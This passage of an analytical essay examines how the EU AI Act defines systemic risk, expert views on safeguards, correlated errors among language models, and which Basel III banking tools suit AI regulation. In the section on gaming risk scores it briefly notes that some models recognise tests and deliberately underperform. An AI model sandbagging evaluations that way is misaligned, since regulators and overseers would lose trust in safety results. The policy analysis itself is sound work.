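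They accept that lawmakers may want to apply the heavy duties only to some developers, to spare small firms or to focus enforcement where it matters most. But they want the Act to state this as a policy choice rather than build it into the definition of systemic risk. This sensible distinction would let the EU admit that a small model can be dangerous without regulating every small model.

Hacker and colleagues object, second, to the requirement that a systemic risk have an impact on the "Union market". If this means only economic impact, a serious threat to democracy or human dignity might not count unless someone could show that it also hurt business. The Act's basis in internal-market law does not fully explain the requirement, because the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis and no such requirement for systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues would drop it. Until it is dropped,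 they suggest reading "market" to include the fundamental rights that EU law builds into the market.

Finally, they criticise the Code for leaving fundamental rights out of its four named risks, apart from a limited role in harmful manipulation. The second route partly addresses this gap, but only if companies use it properly.

Carey is more concerned about vagueness than narrowness. Legislators did not know what harm advanced AI would do, and Carey argues that they wrote this uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. The Act compares each model with the best existing ones and lets the Commission change the thresholds later. A company can learn from this how regulators will classify its model, but not which harms they want to prevent.

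Carey compares the problem with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets. Legislators wanted small fish to escape because scientists thought this would protect stocks. Experts later warned that catching the largest fish removes the genes that produce large fish. The AI Act is easier to adjust if the science changes, but Carey sees that flexibility as part of the problem because nobody can know in advance what the rules will require.

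Carey also argues that the Act leaves companies to decide what systemic risk means. Developers helped write the Code, alongside academics and civil society groups, and they assess their own models. They are likely to favour risks they can measure technically, and Carey sees the demotion of fundamental rights as an example.

This criticism fits the second route better than the four named risks. The experts who led the drafting had no financial interest in AI companies, and a signatory can't decide that cyber offence is not systemic. Carey's evidence about the Code also comes from the third draft, not the final text. Carey's objection that a technical focus avoids hard questions about fundamental rights is in some tension with the claim that including those rights makes the law more uncertain. Hacker and colleagues would accept more uncertainty for wider coverage.

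### What experts thought would help

The companion survey by Uuk and colleagues suggests outside scrutiny as one response to the worry that companies judge themselves. The team invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures that developers could take. The 76 who replied rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and discrimination. Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

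Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% of the experts agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for independent audits before release. Almost two-thirds of the experts put audits in their top ten measures. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible.

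The experts had to judge each measure under ideal conditions, assuming that the law required it, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised them. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so the survey may have missed practical objections. The survey also did not include loss of control as a separate risk, although AI safety specialists were the largest group.

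Still, the length of the Code's list seems a little less important given these results, because experts thought the same few measures would help against both discrimination and CBRN risks. But an auditor has to know what to look for, and some experts warned that audits alone may not be enough for complex or long-term risks.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The July 2026 amendment seems not to have changed the definition that Hacker and colleagues criticise.

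Companies don't have to sign the Code, and they can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could in principle challenge a company that handled the four named risks well but overlooked another systemic risk.

Other EU rules address some of the risks that the short list leaves out. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess discrimination, but it covers an AI model only when a company builds the model into such a platform or search engine. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the EU postponed those duties in July. For now, the Code's second route therefore matters more for discrimination than its drafters could have expected.

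## Which ideas and tools of banking regulation carry over to AI?

Uuk and colleagues don't propose regulating AI like banking, but others have suggested borrowing from banking regulation. Hacker and colleagues adapt the concept of systemic risk to AI. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes AI counterparts for six mechanisms of Basel III, the international banking rules that regulators drew up after the 2008 crisis. The ideas carry over better than the tools, because most of the tools depend on things that AI developers lack, such as a balance sheet that shows how much loss they can absorb.

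### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues drew four criteria for systemic risk by comparing definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first two are the scale of the harm and whether it is collective, meaning that it goes beyond the sum of individual losses, as when a whole institution stops working. The other two are whether the harm could be irreversible and whether the system is so complex that trouble can spread in ways nobody can fully predict. Unlike the AI Act's definition, these criteria don't depend on how advanced the model is.

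They also distinguish four levels at which the risk can arise:

- **A single model.** Many organisations rely on one model and inherit its flaws.
- **Several models.** Models with similar training data fail together, for example by selling the same shares in a panic.
- **A model and a platform.** The chatbot Grok produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X.
- **A model and an institution.** A predictive policing system learns from biased records and sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

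Common exposure, a weakness that many institutions share, covers the first two levels well. The AI Act regulates developers one at a time, so it is better suited to finding a flaw in one model than to finding a flaw that several models share.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Twenty banks using twenty different models are safer than twenty banks sharing one model only if the different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

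Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so error may not explain the whole difference.

A standard formula shows how much protection a group of models gives. If N models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

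N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between small models on estimation questions, which makes 30 of them worth only 1.65. Even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7. Ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, according to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), so using different models was hardly better than using one.

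But unrelated models will also fail the same questions if those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues used and adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Most of the extra agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models looked unrelated because the method treated any question they all failed as a hard one.

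One way around this is to measure difficulty with a separate group of models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did this for models that judge the quality of other models' answers. It found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, and adjusting for difficulty barely changed it. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. The leading models seem to share some cause of error besides hard questions, though the experiment can't show what it is.

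The results also vary by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while eight other models averaged 0.90. A regulator would therefore have to measure common exposure separately for each important use.

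The average correlation between models can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. Chen compares this with the models that investors used to price bundles of loans, which also needed a higher correlation to explain extreme losses than ordinary ones. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but regulators should still count how often all models fail on the same task.

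So far, there is little sign of this in actual markets. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared 601 American funds whose advisers disclose using AI with 1,422 whose advisers don't. The AI group's returns did not move together more closely than the other group's. Its funds' sales overlapped slightly more in three periods of market stress, but each difference could be due to chance. The study is a weak test because funds that disclose using AI need not use the same AI. Meng and Chen think a direct test would need supervisors' records of which models firms use and for which decisions.

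### Designating the most important firms

Supervisors impose stricter rules on banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, identifies these banks using indicators that include interconnectedness and substitutability. Keller and colleagues applied these two indicators to AI providers. Using them requires detailed data on who depends on whom.

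The AI Act's compute threshold doesn't measure how many people use a model or whether they could switch to another. A small model built into the scheduling software of most hospitals would fall below the threshold, while a huge model that nobody outside the laboratory uses would exceed it. Hacker and colleagues make the same criticism. When the European Commission itself designates a model as posing systemic risk, it can consider the number of users, but that number doesn't show whether they could switch.

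Mehta proposes a class of "systemically important AI institutions", chosen for their capabilities, their share of computing power and how deeply their models are built into other companies' products. The label would apply to a whole laboratory rather than to one model. Mehta concedes that banks spent decades reporting data before anyone could measure the links between them, and that the equivalent measurements for AI don't exist yet.

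Britain's regime for critical third parties lets the government designate suppliers whose failure would threaten financial stability. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, confirmed that AI providers could qualify. By April 2026, more than a year after the regime began, the government had not designated any suppliers.

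### Capital buffers and "compute-at-risk"

A bank must hold more equity against a risky loan than against a safe one. Regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, add up the weighted assets, and require capital in proportion to the total, with a buffer above the minimum. This works because accountants can audit what the bank owns and owes, and because equity absorbs a loss whatever caused it.

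Mehta's version requires riskier AI systems to undergo more testing and independent audits, with tighter limits on what they can do. It covers systems that laboratories use internally, which existing rules mostly miss. The main measure is "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

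Mehta's example is an imaginary research agent that about 400 employees use inside a laboratory. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The agent has many tools and a lasting memory but can't release code by itself, so A is 0.70. R is only 0.15, although the agent writes to a system that feeds the company's products.

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The laboratory has disclosed only some of the agent's access to tools, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach:

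3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the agent falls into it only because of the uncertainty. This is clever because it gives laboratories a reason to disclose more.

Two other measures complete the assessment. The first counts hours of adversarial testing, but gives less weight to hours from testers who work for the laboratory or have limited access to the model. The agent's 1,680 hours count as 588, below the required 1,000. The second scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. The laboratory must therefore restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and add no users or tools. All the thresholds are illustrative.

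Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the rest of the industry, which creates a problem that Hacker and colleagues also see in the AI Act. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous as the industry's leader, the example agent's A would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve, although it would be just as dangerous. ECAR also scores each model separately, so it can't show whether two models share a flaw. Mehta leaves the search for shared flaws to a central coordinator, who would look for signs such as the same attack working on several laboratories' systems.

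The bigger difference is that testing doesn't absorb losses. A bank with enough equity survives a bad loan that nobody foresaw. Testing a model for 1,000 hours makes an accident less likely, but doesn't help the laboratory once one happens.

### Gaming the numbers

Regulators let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, and banks have often gamed the risk weights by choosing assumptions that made their assets look safer and so reduced the capital they needed. The Basel Committee responded by rebuilding the rules for trading risks and limiting how much banks can gain from using their own models. A bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard method.

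AI companies would have the same incentive to understate autonomy and reach. Mehta suggests scoring both with standard tables, publishing each company's own score beside the standard one, and using outside audits with penalties for false reports. However, a floor is only as reliable as the standard method used to set it, and nobody has yet calibrated such a method for AI. Scoring AI safety also has a problem that scoring loans doesn't, because some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

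To check the scores, regulators would need their own technical staff, which is the sixth mechanism in Mehta's mapping. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU's AI Office already employ such staff.

### Counter-cyclical buffers

During a credit boom, supervisors can make banks build up extra capital. In a downturn they release it so that banks can take losses and keep lending. They base the decision partly on how far lending has risen above its usual level relative to the size of the economy.

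Mehta would tighten AI rules when capabilities advance quickly and relax them when progress slows. A "capability surge index" would track results on dangerous-capability tests, progress on benchmarks and growth in the leading laboratories' combined ECAR. Regulators could depart from the index but would have to explain their decisions publicly.

The analogy is weak here. Banks save capital in good times to use in bad ones, but a laboratory has nothing comparable to release. Models from the last surge also remain in use when progress slows, so the danger may not fall. Mehta's main argument for relaxing the rules is political, that regulations which sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. This may be true, but it isn't evidence that the risk has fallen.

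AI also changes much faster than credit. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, a rate equal to eightfold growth in a year. Mehta proposes measuring change over weeks or a few quarters and tightening controls immediately if a model crosses a danger threshold. The immediate trigger looks more useful than the index, but it is an ordinary safety measure that takes little from banking regulation.

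### Stress tests

In a bank stress test, supervisors imagine a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses and check whether it would have enough capital left. The test needs a plausible scenario, good accounts and a clear pass mark.

Financial regulators are starting to use stress tests for threats from AI. In January 2026, British MPs called for AI-specific tests of market shocks, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Breeden replied in April that the Bank of England was analysing AI scenarios and working to add them to its cyber and operational tests. The Bank has since decided to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

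Herding is harder to test because it depends on how AI agents respond to each other. In the BIS's *Project Logos*, central banks are building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. Breeden hopes such work will show which design choices make agents herd, and whether markets need a kill switch to stop trading when faulty models cause a crash.

These are tests of the financial system. For AI developers, Mehta proposes exercises simulating events such as an insider trying to steal a model or several laboratories making a sudden advance together. Observers would measure how quickly people notice and respond. These exercises are worth doing, but they resemble fire drills more than bank stress tests, because there is no figure like remaining capital for judging whether a laboratory would survive.

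### Disclosure without a market price

Basel III requires banks to publish information about their risks in a standard format. Investors and lenders can then compare banks and charge the riskier ones more, which gives banks a reason to be careful even when no supervisor is watching.

Mehta proposes that AI laboratories publish their computing use, safety results and number of incidents. The AI Act's documentation and incident-reporting duties already cover part of this, as do the reports that companies issue with new models. A standard format would make those reports easier to compare.

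But no market price tracks how dangerous a developer's models are. Investors constantly reprice AI companies, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes repeated swings in expectations about their future earnings. Earnings are a poor guide to safety, though, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on people who own no shares. A company's share price might even rise if the company cut its testing to release a model sooner.

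### Resolution plans and the missing lender

Large banks must plan how to close without causing other banks to fail. These resolution plans, or living wills, depend on authorities with the power to carry them out and on money to cover the losses. Deposit insurance protects customers, and some of the bank's debt can absorb losses so that essential services continue.

The AI counterpart is a plan for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model. Writing one before an emergency would show which products and customers depend on the model. Mehta notes that Anthropic's early safety policy contained commitments to pause, but a 2026 revision replaced them with roadmaps and risk reports. A formal requirement would be harder to withdraw than a company's own commitment.

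Customers need plans too. Breeden asks whether financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to take over one another's basic functions in a crisis, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do. For AI, the obvious backup is a rival's model, which would help in an outage but perhaps not against a flaw that both models share. Whatever plans are in place, developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

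When a sound bank runs out of cash, the central bank can lend to it. Mehta sees no equivalent for AI, because no authority can supply something that stops the damage if a misaligned system spreads. Prevention therefore matters more than it does in banking, but the tools for it are less proven.

### The danger of false assurance

Mehta raises serious objections to the whole scheme. Its scores are estimates built on other estimates, AI may change too fast for supervisors to keep up, and the American agencies that would run it show little interest in enforcement. Ratios and tiers could make AI regulation look rigorous even if the conditions that make them work in banking are missing. Another reason for caution is that the interactions behind a financial collapse probably don't occur in any other field (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*).

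Mehta replies that the proposal copies what the banking tools do, not their exact form, and that pilot exercises would test and correct the scores. This is a good answer for a research project but less reassuring for a law, because a government could adopt the numbers before anyone had tested them, and companies could then cite an official score.

The table sorts the tools by whether they can do for AI what they do in banking. Mehta would probably rate the two kinds of buffer more favorably. Stricter rules for riskier systems are sensible, but they don't need to be called buffers, because they don't absorb losses.

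| Tool | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designating important firms | Yes | Dependence and lack of substitutes matter for AI suppliers too, and regulators can collect the data |
| Technical staff at regulators | Yes | Several governments already have them |
| Stress tests | In part | Exercises can test the response to an accident, but there is no clear pass mark |
| Public disclosure | In part | Companies can publish comparable results, but markets don't price the danger |
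| Resolution plans | In part | Companies can plan a shutdown, but nobody can recall a downloaded model |
| Capital buffers | No | Testing makes accidents less likely but doesn't absorb losses |
| Counter-cyclical buffers | No | Laboratories build up nothing that regulators could release in a crisis |
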